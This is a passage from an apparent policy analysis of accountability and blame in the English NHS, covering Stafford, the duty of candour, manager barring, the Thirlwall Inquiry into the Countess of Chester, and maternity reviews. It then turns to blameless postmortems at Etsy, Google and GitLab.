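| Chief executive and chair | Both stepped down in March 2009, shortly before the Healthcare Commission published its findings |
| Head of the regional health authority in 2005–06 | He became chief executive of the whole NHS in 2006 and stayed until 2014 |
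| The trust | Courts fined it £200,000 in 2014 and £500,000 in 2015, and neighbouring trusts took over its hospitals |

The sisters' regulator was able to strike them off because they were licensed nurses. Martin Yeates, the chief executive, lost his job but could not be struck off, because no regulator licensed NHS managers. He did not give evidence to the inquiries in person because of ill health. David Nicholson, who had briefly run the regional authority, said he had not known how bad the care was, and Francis did not single him out.

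The first fine concerned Gillian Astbury, a diabetic woman who died in 2007 after nurses failed to give her insulin. The second concerned four more elderly patients. Both came out of public money. The trust no longer ran any hospitals when it received the second, so that fine could not have made anyone there more careful.

### Francis and Berwick on punishment

Francis did not want scapegoats, but he did want enforceable duties. He proposed a legal duty on trusts and individual staff to tell patients about serious harm, with criminal penalties for people who obstructed this or deliberately misled patients or regulators. He also wanted a way to remove unfit directors. If that and a new code of conduct did not work, he thought the government should consider a professional regulator for managers.

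The government also asked Don Berwick for advice. Berwick, an American doctor, had run Medicare and, with Lucian Leape, had reviewed progress five years after the Institute of Medicine's report. In his August 2013 review, he urged the NHS to "abandon blame as a tool" and to trust the good intentions of its staff. He called fear "toxic to both safety and improvement". But he also backed a criminal offence for reckless or wilful neglect, and penalties for leaders who misled regulators. He expected prosecutions to be extremely rare.

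These positions are compatible with each other and with just culture, since Berwick reserved the criminal law for recklessness. He and Francis disagreed more about everyday conduct. Berwick wanted an automatic duty to tell patients about errors only for serious incidents, because he thought that extending it to every error would produce paperwork and defensiveness. Francis had seen a hospital where people kept quiet unless forced to speak.

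### The duty of candour

The duty of candour legally requires healthcare providers in England to tell patients or families when an incident in their care appears to have caused moderate harm or worse, or could still do so. According to the UK government's *Leading the NHS* (2025), it has applied to NHS trusts since 2014 and to other registered providers since 2015.

The heparin patient needed a transfusion and four extra days in hospital, which would probably qualify. Someone from the trust would have to tell the patient in person as soon as reasonably practicable, give a truthful account of what the trust knew, explain what it would investigate next, apologise, and follow up in writing. The trust would not have to offer money, although an American hospital with a voluntary disclosure program might.

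The legal duty of candour falls on the trust. The government rejected Francis's proposal for a criminal offence covering individual staff, although doctors and nurses have a similar professional duty, enforced by their regulators. Managers without a clinical licence have no such regulator, so a director who cut the night rota could stay silent at less personal risk than a nurse.

The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects hospitals, can prosecute a trust that does not tell the patient or fails to follow up properly. The maximum fine is £2,500 for each offence. The first prosecution did not come for almost six years. In September 2020 a court fined the Plymouth hospitals trust £1,600, plus more than £10,000 in costs, for failing to give a prompt explanation and apology to the family of a 91-year-old woman who had died after an endoscopy. Spire, a private company, received a £5,000 fine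 in 2021 over patients at its Leeds hospital. The CQC has also issued fixed penalties of £1,250, including 13 to the Royal Cornwall trust.

These sums are trivial compared with a hospital's budget, but large fines might discourage a trust that had already missed the deadline from disclosing the error at all. The number of fines is also a poor measure of how often hospitals fail to disclose errors, since families who never suspect an error have no reason to complain.

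The government's review found that the duty of candour works well in some places but is "underwhelming in totality". A clinical negligence solicitor who had campaigned for the duty wrote in Mondaq's *Duty Of Candour* that the gap between law and practice remains wide after more than a decade. The solicitor attributed the gap to more than one cause, including overstretched staff and a lack of support for clinicians when things go wrong.

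### Ill-treatment and wilful neglect

Before 2015, wilfully neglecting a patient was a specific offence only in certain circumstances, such as when the patient lacked mental capacity. The Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015 extended the offence to nearly all health care and to adult social care. A care worker who ill-treats or wilfully neglects someone in their care can go to prison for up to five years. Neglect is wilful if the person knows about the risk or does not care, which is close to Marx's definition of recklessness. The nurse who misread the heparin label would not be guilty, because she believed she had the right drug.

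The Act's definition of a care worker includes managers and directors, but the offence applies only to someone who "has the care of" the patient. A director who sets a rota from an office is unlikely to fit that description.

A second offence applies to the organisation. Prosecutors have to prove that a worker ill-treated or wilfully neglected a patient, that the provider ran its services in a grossly negligent way, and that the mistreatment would not have happened, or would have been less likely, without this failing. A court can impose an unlimited fine and order the provider to publicise its conviction.

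That first requirement would have been a serious obstacle at Stafford. A nurse who never gets to a patient because she has too many others has not wilfully neglected him. If nobody on the ward committed the offence, the trust did not either, however badly the board had staffed the ward. The law is therefore less effective against a provider that gives decent employees too much work than against one that tolerates a cruel employee.

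Courts have convicted staff of the individual offence for conduct few people would defend. Catherine Hudson, a nurse on the stroke unit at Blackpool Victoria Hospital, sedated patients to give herself an easier shift. In December 2023 a judge sentenced her to seven years and two months in prison for this and other offences. No comparably prominent case has led to an NHS trust or its directors being convicted of wilful neglect.

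After Francis and Berwick raised concerns about leaders who deceive regulators, Parliament also made it an offence for a provider to supply certain false or misleading information. A director who consented to the deception can be personally guilty. This measure targets senior leaders most directly, but it would not apply to a director who told the truth about a dangerous rota.

### The fit and proper person test

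The fit and proper person test, which the government introduced for NHS bodies in November 2014, applies to directors of healthcare providers. A trust must satisfy itself that each director is of good character, has the necessary skills and experience, and has not been responsible for, or party to, serious misconduct or mismanagement in an earlier post.

The test's main weakness was that each trust judged its own directors. The CQC could criticise a trust for checking its directors badly, but it could not declare a director unfit or ban anyone. A trust that wanted a chief executive quickly had a reason not to examine a promising candidate's past too closely.

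Tom Kark, a barrister, reviewed the test in 2019 after serious management failures at a community health trust in Liverpool. According to the UK government's original consultation paper, *Leading the NHS*, he identified a perception that poor managers were moving from one high-profile job to another. Kark thought that trusts often treated the checks as form-filling. They had no common standard of competence to apply and no central record to consult. Departing executives often negotiated confidential settlements and uninformative references. This suited both them and the old trust, which avoided a dispute, but it left the next trust uninformed about their record.

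He recommended a shared standard, a database of directors, mandatory references and a new body that could bar people for serious misconduct. The government did not accept the barring power at the time.

The other ideas took effect in September 2023 with NHS England's new framework, which requires a trust to complete a standard reference whenever a board member leaves, even if the person has no new job. The reference includes disciplinary findings and unresolved investigations. Trusts repeat the test every year and record the result on the NHS staff database. The framework also covers integrated care boards, which plan and pay for local services.

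A future employer should therefore learn more than it would have in 2014. But the chair of the old trust still oversees what goes into the file, and the new trust can still accept a bad reference. If the director of the heparin hospital left with no complaint or investigation about the rota, his reference could be clean.

### The decision to bar managers

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate NHS managers, and the government's consultation received 4,924 responses. Of the online respondents, 92% agreed that managers should be regulated, as did 79% of the managers among them. People chose whether to respond, and more than half of the online respondents were health and care staff who were not managers, so the figures do not represent NHS staff or the public. Even so, the level of support among managers is striking.

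Respondents agreed less about the method. A full register, like those for doctors and nurses, would admit only people who could show that they met a standard, whereas a barring list names people who have fallen below one. Online respondents slightly preferred a barring list, while organisations slightly preferred a register. In July 2025 the government chose a barring list for directors of NHS bodies and the people who report directly to them. The Health and Care Professions Council (HCPC), which already regulates 15 professions including paramedics and physiotherapists, would run it.

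Under the proposal, the HCPC would screen complaints about a manager, investigate serious ones and decide whether to add the person to the list. People on the list could not hold senior NHS posts, but they could appeal to an independent court, probably the High Court. Examples of serious misconduct include criminal offences, dishonesty and deliberate bullying. Ministers also named silencing whistleblowers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Regulation of NHS Managers* (2025).

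The government estimated that the scheme would cost £5 million to £10 million to set up and at most £2.75 million a year to run. The running cost is based on about 25,000 managers at £110 each, many more than the first version of the scheme would cover. Creating a new regulator would have added over £10 million to the setup cost.

Misconduct is a narrow category, and Stafford's directors would mostly have fallen outside it. They cut too many nurses and did not find out how the cuts affected patients. Some of that might have counted as misconduct if a director had lied about it or punished staff for raising it, but a sincere decision to put finance first probably would not have, however disastrous. The government had good reasons for wanting to keep ordinary performance management out of the scheme. Managers have to choose between services every year, and few would take a job in a struggling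 hospital if a bad outcome could end their career.

The consultation asked whether leaders should have a legal duty to record, consider and respond to any concern about patient care, which would have come closer to addressing what happened at Stafford. Respondents overwhelmingly supported the duty, but the government rejected it as complicated, expensive and potentially harmful to openness. It said the new system would instead hold leaders accountable for having working procedures. Donnelly's reports show the limits of that approach, since Stafford had a procedure for reporting incidents and she used it.

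### Objections from both sides

Managers in Partnership (MiP), the managers' union, prefers a barring list to full regulation. MiP's *Professional regulation still more questions than answers* called a full register a monumental waste of resources during large cuts to NHS management. The union wants a clear definition of what leads to barring, so that employers cannot use the list to settle ordinary disputes. It also argues that penalties will achieve little unless managers get training and support.

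Those who want more regulation object that a barring list does nothing to raise the competence of managers whose conduct isn't serious enough for barring. It also means the HCPC can only end someone's career in senior management or take no action. Several organisations asked for warnings, conditions and suspensions as well. Without them, a panel that thinks a manager deserves a reprimand may impose no sanction. The government has not ruled out lesser sanctions, but they would cost more.

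Many directors are also doctors, nurses or accountants who already have their own regulator. A medical director might face two investigations over the same decision, or the HCPC might bar her from the board while she continued to treat patients. The government has suggested leaving clinicians to their existing regulators, or sending mainly managerial cases to the HCPC. Either rule would be awkward if, for example, a medical director ignored a warning about a surgeon, since that is both a clinical and a managerial failure.

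Very senior managers at the worst-rated trusts already face a personal financial penalty. According to MiP, they do not receive the annual pay rise, and in October 2025 NHS England told trusts in its recovery programme to withhold that year's 3.25% rise from executives. But the penalty depends on where someone works, so it also falls on new executives hired to fix the trust's problems.

### The legislation in late 2026

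The barring scheme does not yet exist. The government plans to create it through secondary legislation, which needs a three-month consultation on a draft and then a vote in both houses of Parliament. It had expected the parliamentary stage in the second half of 2026, with the scheme starting within a year of the law being made. In November 2026, the health minister Karin Smyth was still describing the scheme as a future change, saying in *Minister Smyth speech at the NHS Alliance Autumn Conference* that an unfit leader would no longer be able to "simply move to another leadership role elsewhere in the NHS".

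Funding was one unresolved question. According to Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2025), Smyth had told Parliament a year earlier that the HCPC could not pay for the scheme with fees from the professions it already regulates, and that officials were still working out the cost to the government. The Thirlwall Inquiry, which examined how managers at the Countess of Chester Hospital responded to doctors' warnings, has asked for a wider scheme covering all NHS managers by September 2027, according to Mondaq's *The Thirlwall Report*.

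The Health Bill is a separate and much larger measure, which would abolish NHS England and move most of its functions into the health department. It reached its second reading in the House of Lords on 13 October 2026. Weightmans' *Health Bill 2026* (2026) explains that it would also move the Health Services Safety Investigations Body into the CQC. That would put investigators who promise witnesses a "safe space" inside the organisation that prosecutes hospitals. Even with strict rules to separate the two, a nurse might reasonably hesitate to talk to investigators. After objections about independence, the government said it would reconsider this part of the bill.

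The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, which the government introduced in September 2025, would go further than any of the healthcare measures. It is known as the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 football stadium disaster and the official cover-up that followed. As introduced, the bill would require public bodies and their officials to be candid with inquiries, inquests and similar investigations. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly failed to do so could go to prison for up to two years. The bill would also make it an offence to seriously mislead the public. NHS trusts are public bodies, so a chief executive who hid documents from an inquest could personally face a criminal charge.

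In January 2026 ministers postponed the bill's remaining stages in the Commons because of a dispute over how the duty should apply to the intelligence services. Burnham, who had campaigned for such a law for years, has since become prime minister. The bill's strongest duties would apply only once an official investigation is under way, which at Stafford was several years after the board cut nursing staff.

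## The Countess of Chester and managers who did not act on clinicians' concerns

At Stafford, a nurse filed about 100 incident reports and managers did little with them. At two other English hospitals, in Bristol and Chester, consultants (the most senior doctors) took their warnings directly to executives, who were also slow to act.

### Stephen Bolsin and the Bristol heart operations

Stephen Bolsin became a consultant anaesthetist at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in 1988. He soon noticed that heart operations on babies took longer there than at his previous hospital, and that more of the babies died. He wrote to the chief executive, John Roylance, in 1990, and later collected death rates with a colleague. The surgeons went on operating. In January 1995 they operated on Joshua Loveday, aged 18 months, although Bolsin had objected at a meeting the evening before. The hospital brought in outside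 reviewers only after Joshua died.

In 1998 the General Medical Council struck off Roylance and one surgeon, and restricted the practice of another. It could punish Roylance for a management failure only because he was also a doctor. In 2001 a public inquiry led by the lawyer Ian Kennedy estimated that 30 to 35 more children under one had died at Bristol between 1991 and 1995 than would have died at a typical unit. In his foreword to the inquiry's *Final Report*, Kennedy described failings "both of organisations and of people", and thought dedicated staff had attempted more than they could do well.

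### What the consultants told managers at Chester

On 15 September 2026, Lady Justice Thirlwall, a Court of Appeal judge, published the report of a public inquiry into the Countess of Chester Hospital in north-west England. A jury had convicted Lucy Letby, a nurse on the hospital's neonatal unit, in 2023 of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder six others, and a second jury convicted her in 2024 of attempting to murder one more. Thirlwall took these verdicts as her starting point and did not examine whether they were right. Letby says she is innocent.

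Three babies died on the unit within two weeks in June 2015. The unit's lead consultant, Stephen Brearey, noticed that Letby had been on duty but did not yet suspect her. In August a blood test suggested that somebody had given another baby, Baby F, insulin that no doctor had prescribed. A clinician treating him dismissed the possibility that this was deliberate and did not tell managers. The Journal's *‘Complete failure’ to protect babies from nurse Lucy Letby, inquiry finds* reported Thirlwall's view that calling the police would have been unavoidable if staff had acted on the result. She also concluded that the hospital should have taken Letby off the unit after another baby died in October.

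In February 2016 Brearey reviewed the deaths with a neonatologist from Liverpool and sent the results to the medical and nursing directors, who did not meet him until May. At that meeting, consultants told senior managers about the high death rate and one nurse's regular presence, but nobody considered safeguarding, the procedures for protecting children from abuse. Letby continued to work on the unit. Two brothers from a set of triplets died there on 23 and 24 June. On the evening of 24 June, Brearey phoned the manager on call and asked her to keep Letby off the unit, but she refused. The hospital moved Letby to administrative duties in July.

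Some consultants wanted the police to investigate. When they discussed this by email, the medical director replied that action was under way and told them to stop emailing about it. Executives commissioned reviews instead. A team from the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health visited in September 2016 to examine how the unit ran, and recommended a detailed review of each death. A London neonatologist then reviewed the case notes and advised a forensic investigation of four cases. Thirlwall found that none of the hospital's reviews had addressed whether somebody was harming the babies.

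Letby had meanwhile filed a grievance about her removal, and the hospital upheld it. In January 2017 executives told the consultants to apologise to her, which they did in writing, and asked two of them to enter mediation with her. Bond Turner's *Thirlwall Inquiry Report Published* (2026), by solicitors for some of the families, reports that the inquiry found that clinicians who raised concerns were themselves investigated.

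The board heard the executives' version of events. The health policy scholar Chris Ham (2026) writes in *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report* that an extraordinary board meeting in July 2016 accepted the executives' plan despite the consultants' concerns about Letby. One non-executive director thought she would be a danger to patients even under supervision and raised this with the nursing director. In January 2017 board members received the royal college's report, which listed six points under the heading "immediate recommendations". The minutes record the chief executive saying it recommended "nothing immediate". The BBC's Judith Moritz reported from the inquiry hearing that he denied this was false, saying he took an immediate recommendation to mean one that required action that day.

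Parents learned about the review and the rise in deaths from the press, according to Mondaq's summary of the inquiry's findings. The hospital called the police in May 2017, ten months after it moved Letby. Families did not know that anyone suspected a nurse until the police arrested her in July 2018, according to UKNIP's *Babies ‘could have been saved’ as Lucy Letby inquiry finds ‘complete failure’*.

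### Which findings depend on the convictions

The Court of Appeal twice refused Letby permission to appeal. In February 2025 an international panel of doctors said it had found no medical evidence of murder, and that the babies had died or collapsed from natural causes or poor care. Her lawyers took the panel's findings to the Criminal Cases Review Commission, an independent body that can send a case back to the Court of Appeal. According to Ham, the commission was still considering her application as of 19 September 2026.

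Former senior managers asked Thirlwall to pause her inquiry until the commission had finished. She refused and, according to the charity Patient Safety Learning, replied that her report would describe "a total failure of safeguarding at every level" whatever happened to the convictions. She was right that this finding does not depend on the verdicts, though some other parts of her report are less independent of them.

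| Finding | If a court quashed the convictions |
|---|---|
| Nobody started safeguarding procedures | It would stand, because suspicion is enough to require them |
| The board did not routinely receive information about neonatal deaths | It would stand |
| Managers were concerned for the hospital's reputation, which contributed to the delay | It would stand, although the delay might have done less harm |
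| Parents were not told about concerns and reviews | It would stand |
| The reviews did not ask whether somebody was harming babies | It would stand, although the reviewers' other explanations might prove correct |
| Acting on Baby F's blood test would have led to the police | It would stand in part, since doctors should have followed up an abnormal result whatever its cause |
| Earlier action would have saved some babies | It would fall, at least as Thirlwall reasoned it |

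The last row contains the most serious charge against the managers. Thirlwall said the two triplets "should not have died", because the hospital should have removed Letby after the meeting in May 2016. If Letby did not kill them, removing her would not have saved them.

Some of the executives' doubts about the consultants' theory would then look justified, but their response would not, because they still would not have known why babies were dying. If the panel is right about poor care, a prompt, independent investigation of each death might have protected later patients and might also have cleared Letby.

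The same uncertainty affects the criminal investigation of the hospital's former leaders. On 30 June 2025 Cheshire police arrested three people who had held senior posts there, on suspicion of gross negligence manslaughter, and released them on bail. In September 2026 Ham reported that police were still investigating them, and the hospital for corporate manslaughter. He added that police had arrested one person on suspicion of perverting the course of justice, but mentioned no charges. Police need only reasonable suspicion to arrest someone, but prosecutors would have to prove that a manager's own gross failing caused a death, which would be very difficult if the convictions were overturned.

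### Judging the managers by the tests for nurses

The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Transcript of Legal representatives of Core Participants Opening Statements 13 September 2024* (2024) records a lawyer for the hospital's side asking the inquiry to avoid hindsight, and arguing that managers, doctors and nurses were ordinary people in a busy hospital and that the nurse in question was popular, experienced and apparently caring. This in effect applies the substitution test. Many managers in the same position would probably have found the consultants' suspicion hard to believe, and Thirlwall found that senior nurses never accepted that it might be justified.

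The next question in NHS England's *Being fair tool* is whether there was an agreed and workable protocol. Thirlwall found no protocol for suspected deliberate harm by a member of staff, which counts in the managers' favour. But under national safeguarding guidance, employers were already supposed to tell a designated council officer within one working day of receiving an allegation that someone working with children had harmed a child, whether or not they believed the allegation.

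The consultants did not use the procedure either. Thirlwall described a "complete failure at all levels", and said nobody seemed to have understood that colleagues did not need to be sure of guilt. Ignorance across the whole hospital is a good reason to change the training, but it is a weaker excuse for a nursing or medical director, whose job includes knowing the procedure, than for a junior nurse.

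Ignorance also does not explain everything the managers did. The hospital's risk register, which listed and scored dangers, had no entry about the neonatal deaths until July 2016. In that entry, the hospital scored the risk to its reputation above the risk to patients, which a missing protocol would not explain.

### Had just culture gone too far?

*Reflections on the Thirlwall Inquiry, accountability, and patient safety*, a law firm's article published on Mondaq after Thirlwall's report, argued that the NHS may have become so intent on avoiding blame and finding system failures that it is reluctant to hold individuals to account. The firm did not want a return to punishment, but it thought some organisations had mistaken just culture for an absence of personal accountability. It presented this as a concern raised by the inquiry, although it quoted no passage in which Thirlwall blamed just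 culture for the delay.

Mondaq's summary quotes Thirlwall on accountability. "Once suspicion of harm is reported in good faith, managers and leaders must act," she wrote, and she warned that "NHS England cannot operate on the basis that harm is unthinkable". She also found that the NHS had treated the duty to tell families about harm as "a defensive mechanism rather than an involvement mechanism". She was criticising leaders for protecting the institution, not for tolerating error too much.

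The dates also count against the law firm's reading. NHS England published the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, which the firm cites as the embodiment of just culture, in 2022, five years after the hospital called the police. The *A just culture guide* dates from 2018. The ideas were older than either document, so the hospital's managers may have absorbed them. But managers at Bristol ignored Bolsin in the early 1990s, when blaming somebody was still the usual response to error.

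The executives at Chester did confront individuals. They required the doctors who had reported a danger to apologise for doing so. The main point of a no-blame culture is to protect people who report in good faith, and the hospital did the opposite. Its support for Letby could look like a no-blame approach only if one considers her alone.

The law firm's reading fits the reviews. A systems review generally assumes that staff meant well, which is nearly always correct, but a reviewer who relies on that assumption cannot detect deliberate harm. According to Mondaq's *Thirlwall Inquiry Report*, another law firm's summary, a central finding was that external reviews cannot substitute for a police referral when someone suspects deliberate harm.

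The order of questions in the NHS tools has made this harder. The first question in the 2018 guide was whether there was any intention to cause harm, but in the current *Being fair tool* that question comes third. The new order suits a heparin error but would be dangerous in a unit where a doctor already suspects a colleague of killing patients.

The other explanation is that concern for reputation drove the delay, and it has more direct support. Thirlwall concluded that senior managers' worries about the hospital's reputation were one reason they took so long to call the police. Judith Smith, a health policy professor who gave expert evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry, cited earlier inquiries that found blame and fear among local leaders and boards, which made them more interested in "narratives of success and reputation management" than in admitting problems.

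If Smith is right, the NHS has too much blame at the top, and threatening managers with more could make them hide more. This is a serious objection to simply increasing penalties for leaders, but a weaker one to penalties for concealment, which managers can avoid by telling the truth.

The law firm also added leadership failures and system weaknesses to Marx's categories of human error, at-risk behaviour and reckless conduct, and said that only human error should generally be free of personal sanctions. Marx recommended coaching for at-risk behaviour, and it is unclear whom an employer should sanction for a system weakness. An organisation that followed the firm's list literally would be considerably more punitive than the just culture the firm said it was defending.

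### What Thirlwall recommended

Thirlwall made 17 recommendations. The most relevant to blame is a one-page protocol for suspected deliberate harm, which she asked NHS England to produce by 31 March 2027. According to the Thirlwall Inquiry's *Chapter 45*, the protocol must tell managers that their own belief or disbelief and the reporter's uncertainty are irrelevant. They must act immediately on a suspicion raised in good faith. They may decide against further action only if the concern is obviously irrational or malicious, and they must record that judgement. The first step is likely to be moving the suspected person away from patients while someone investigates.

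This protocol separates protecting patients from deciding guilt, much as the Court of Appeal did in the Bawa-Garba case. It would also have made the executives' decision easier, since they could have moved Letby without taking the consultants' side. But it can harm staff who are wrongly suspected. A nurse who happens to be on duty for several deaths could lose her clinical work for months, and colleagues will guess why. The protocol's fairness will depend on how quickly the investigation follows. Thirlwall suggested that the government consider an independent panel of experts for this purpose.

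Hospitals could also be too quick to suspect a crime. The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Transcript of Legal representatives of Core Participants Opening Statements 12 September 2024* (2024) records one lawyer's view of the inquiry into Beverley Allitt, a nurse convicted in 1993 of murdering four children at a hospital in Lincolnshire. In the lawyer's view, the Allitt report deliberately asked staff only to keep their minds open to the possibility of a crime. Expecting them to put crime first after every unexplained event would, on this view, create "a culture of misplaced blame, fear and criminal investigation".

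For managers, Thirlwall wanted:

- the planned barring scheme to cover all NHS managers, clinical and non-clinical, by September 2027
- an individual duty of candour for every manager, in codes of conduct and employment contracts
- evidence, when a senior manager moves between trusts, that the move has nothing to do with capability or misconduct

The third of these responds to what happened at Chester, where the chief executive eventually moved to a leadership post elsewhere in the NHS. According to Ham, Thirlwall called the announcement of his departure "another exercise in spin". Barring managers does not supply better ones, though, and she agreed in the Thirlwall Inquiry's *Chapter 37* that the NHS does not have enough with the right skills. She also noted the strong emphasis on finance in the Countess's annual reports, which recalls Stafford.

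On the day of publication, the health secretary, Yvette Cooper, apologised to the families and promised to look further at regulating managers, but she did not commit the government to the wider barring scheme.

Ham thought Thirlwall had overlooked the board. The NHS code of governance gives the board "final and definitive responsibility" for failures in the quality of care, yet Thirlwall hardly criticised it, while criticising the executives heavily. Kennedy at Bristol and Francis at Stafford had criticised boards. Ham, who has sat on several boards, acknowledged that their position can be weak, because non-executives typically work three or four days a month, few have clinical expertise, and they rely on the executives for information.

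He went too far in saying that Thirlwall's recommendations offer no remedy. She asked for board-level monitoring of every death of a baby or child, a set route for reporting worrying patterns to senior managers, and safeguarding training for non-executives. These would help a board that doesn't know what is happening. But the Countess's board knew from July 2016 that consultants suspected a nurse, and it accepted the executives' assurances. Better data would not have changed that. The non-executive who objected had some of the same information as his colleagues but was more willing to press the point, and trusts would have to look for that quality when they appoint people.

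### Freedom to Speak Up guardians

The NHS already had a policy for concerns like the consultants'. After Stafford, Robert Francis reviewed how hospitals treated whistleblowers. His 2015 report led to a National Guardian, appointed by the Care Quality Commission according to evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry (2025), and to a Freedom to Speak Up guardian in each trust. Guardians listen to staff who are worried about raising a problem, help them take it to the right person and follow up the response.

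Guardians recorded about 7,000 cases in the year to March 2018 and more than 32,000 in the year to March 2024. In about 4% of the later cases, the person reported some detriment for speaking up. This low share is only partly reassuring, because the staff who most fear retaliation may never contact a guardian. As with incident reports, the rise in cases could reflect more trust, more problems or more guardians.

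Surveys of all staff are a better measure, and they show no improvement. In the 2024 NHS Staff Survey, about 62% said they felt safe speaking up about any concern, and only about half were confident that their organisation would address it. Mondaq's summary of the Thirlwall findings notes that the survey's score for speaking up fell in 2025 to its lowest in five years. *We are not getting safer* (2024), an analysis of earlier results, recommended that NHS England address differences in the answers by ethnic background and at ambulance trusts. Nobody can say what the scores would have been without guardians, and the pandemic and staff shortages may have lowered them. Even so, after ten years of the policy, many staff still do not expect managers to listen.

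Thirlwall found that many guardians lack enough protected time. Their position is also structurally weak because the trust employs them. A guardian can help a nurse get past an obstructive ward manager, but the Chester consultants had already reached the medical director, the nursing director and the chief executive, so a guardian could have added little except a route to the board. Thirlwall also found that the hospital had not properly used its own Speak Out Safely policy, which left the consultants exposed to recrimination.

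The National Guardian's Office is closing. Patient Safety Learning reported that the office's annual report for the year to March 2026 would be its last, following a government-commissioned review of patient safety bodies by Penny Dash. Thirlwall wanted the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman to take over the office's functions, with greater powers to investigate whistleblowers' complaints. An outside investigator would help someone in Brearey's position more than another internal adviser would, provided the investigation took weeks rather than years.

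### Nottingham and the national maternity investigation

Suspected murder by a nurse is extremely rare, so the Chester case alone is weak evidence about other trusts. Maternity care is a better guide because the harm there comes mostly from ordinary poor care. In 2026 the midwife Donna Ockenden published her review of Nottingham University Hospitals, which covered roughly 2,500 families. Courts had already fined the trust £800,000 in 2023 and £1.6 million in 2025 over failures in maternity care. One baby in these cases, Wynter Andrews, died in September 2019, ten months after midwives wrote to the trust's managers to warn that staff shortages could cause a disaster.

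Valerie Amos published the final report of a national maternity investigation on 30 June 2026. The government had asked her to explain why avoidable deaths and injuries continued despite repeated inquiries and hundreds of recommendations. She heard from more than 450 families across the country, according to MAMA Academy (2026), a maternity charity. Families who had a bad experience are more likely to take part, so this number does not show how common poor care is. Their accounts still make it hard to treat Nottingham as an isolated case, especially as the government has also ordered reviews of maternity care in Leeds and Sussex.

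Bill Kirkup's earlier inquiry into East Kent found the same failing among leaders. HSJ's *CEOs and chairs blamed for care failings* reported that Kirkup concluded in 2022 that a series of chairs and chief executives had wrongly believed over 11 years that care was acceptable, and that they should be held accountable. Rob Behrens, a former health ombudsman, told Thirlwall that the reports on East Kent and on Shrewsbury and Telford described staff who felt that leaders did not respect their work.

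Leaders who discount warnings are therefore a recurring problem in the NHS, but inquiries examine only hospitals where something has gone badly wrong, so they cannot show how many trusts received a similar warning and dealt with it. They also do not show that leaders discounted the warnings because of a no-blame doctrine. The midwives who wrote the Nottingham letter were complaining about staffing, and managers could have acted on that complaint without blaming anyone.

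Kirkup also criticised the usual practice of holding leaders accountable by replacing them. National officials had repeatedly pressed East Kent to change its chief executive or chair when problems became public, and he thought the turnover had made the trust worse. Each new leader had a reason to announce a recovery, but none stayed long enough to be held accountable for achieving it.

Thirlwall's team reviewed three decades of NHS inquiries and found that most of their recommendations had not been implemented. According to Solicitors Journal's *Public inquiries*, a House of Lords committee heard evidence that the deaths at Stafford might have been less likely if the NHS had acted on Kennedy's recommendations from Bristol. No law requires a public body even to respond to an inquiry's recommendations. Thirlwall asked for the National Audit Office, which checks government spending, to take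 on auditing whether NHS bodies carry out inquiry recommendations by September 2027.

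## Blameless postmortems in software engineering

Engineers who run large websites also have to decide how to treat a person whose action caused a failure. Many software companies use the blameless postmortem, a written review in which the team assumes everyone acted reasonably on what they knew and looks for causes in the system. The practice came from the same accident research that hospitals had used, and it spread through software in the 2010s.

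### From Etsy to Google

John Allspaw, an engineering leader at the online marketplace Etsy, described blameless postmortems in a 2012 essay that he later reposted on his blog, Kitchen Soap, as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. He drew on Sidney Dekker, who had objected to Wachter and Pronovost's penalties. Dekker uses the term "Bad Apple Theory" for the belief that a company can eliminate error by removing the people who make mistakes. This belief is close to Reason's person approach.

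Allspaw thought this belief led to a cycle in which a company punishes an engineer for a mistake, and other engineers stop trusting their managers and leave out details when something breaks. Managers then know less about how people work, faults stay hidden, and the next failure becomes more likely. He wanted engineers to be able to say, without fear of punishment, what they did and when, what they saw, what they expected and what they had assumed.

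Allspaw denied that this excused anyone from accountability, because the engineer still had to explain the mistake and help prevent the next one. Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* calls this "forward-looking accountability". The obligation is real but light, much like the heparin nurse's duty to report promptly and honestly to her hospital.

Marx wanted organisations to define reckless conduct in advance. Allspaw thought managers could not draw that line alone and relied on the engineers doing the work to say where it was. This partly answers Dekker's question about who gets to decide, but Allspaw did not explain what should happen when engineers thought a colleague had crossed the line. When Etsy (2016) released a guide for postmortem facilitators, he acknowledged that his essay had contained no practical advice.

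Google's 2016 book on site reliability engineering, the company's name for keeping large systems running, made blameless postmortems widely known. Its chapter *Postmortem Culture* cited Allspaw and traced blameless culture to healthcare and aviation, which it said treat every mistake as a chance to strengthen the system. But many healthcare staff still felt that managers held mistakes against them.

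### How a postmortem works

Google's teams decide in advance which events require a postmortem. Common triggers include downtime that users notice, any loss of data, slow recovery, and problems that monitoring missed. Anyone with a stake in the event can also ask for a postmortem. Setting the triggers beforehand makes it harder to skip a postmortem when the event is embarrassing.

The people involved then write the document. According to *Software Engineering at Google* (2017), it includes:

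1. the impact, such as how long the outage lasted, how many requests failed and how much revenue the company lost
2. a timeline of what led to the outage and how staff diagnosed and fixed it
3. the root causes
4. what worked and what did not
5. action items, preferably filed in the company's bug tracker and assigned to specific people

Google engineers Lunney and Lueder (2017) sort action items into five kinds: investigate, mitigate, repair, detect and prevent. Checking each kind helps a team avoid stopping at the quickest fix. In the heparin case, moving the strong vials out of the drawer that night would be mitigation, and buying them with a different cap would be prevention.

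Senior engineers review the draft to check whether the team has found a deep enough cause and given each fix a suitable priority, though Google's chapter does not require a deadline. PagerDuty, which sells software for alerting engineers to failures, advises teams to invite the managers who set their priorities, since those managers decide whether anyone has time to do the fixes. Google shares the finished document as widely as it can within the company and stores it where other teams can find it. The company decides whether to publish it externally.

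Google also rewards engineers for handling failures well. At a company meeting in 2014, an engineer described a release of his that had taken down a critical service, which he had reversed within four minutes. Colleagues gave him two small bonuses, and an audience of thousands applauded. Hospital staff would be unlikely to applaud a nurse who noticed a wrong infusion and stopped it after four minutes, although she would deserve similar credit.

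### GitLab's deleted database

GitLab runs a website where programmers store and work on code. On 31 January 2017, one of its engineers deleted about 300 gigabytes of the live database by running the intended command on the wrong server.

GitLab had a primary database that served users and a secondary copy ready to take over. That evening, spam and a background job overloaded the primary. The job was trying to delete the account of a GitLab employee whom a troll had reported for abuse. By about 11 pm the secondary had fallen too far behind to catch up, so engineers had to empty it and copy the data over again.

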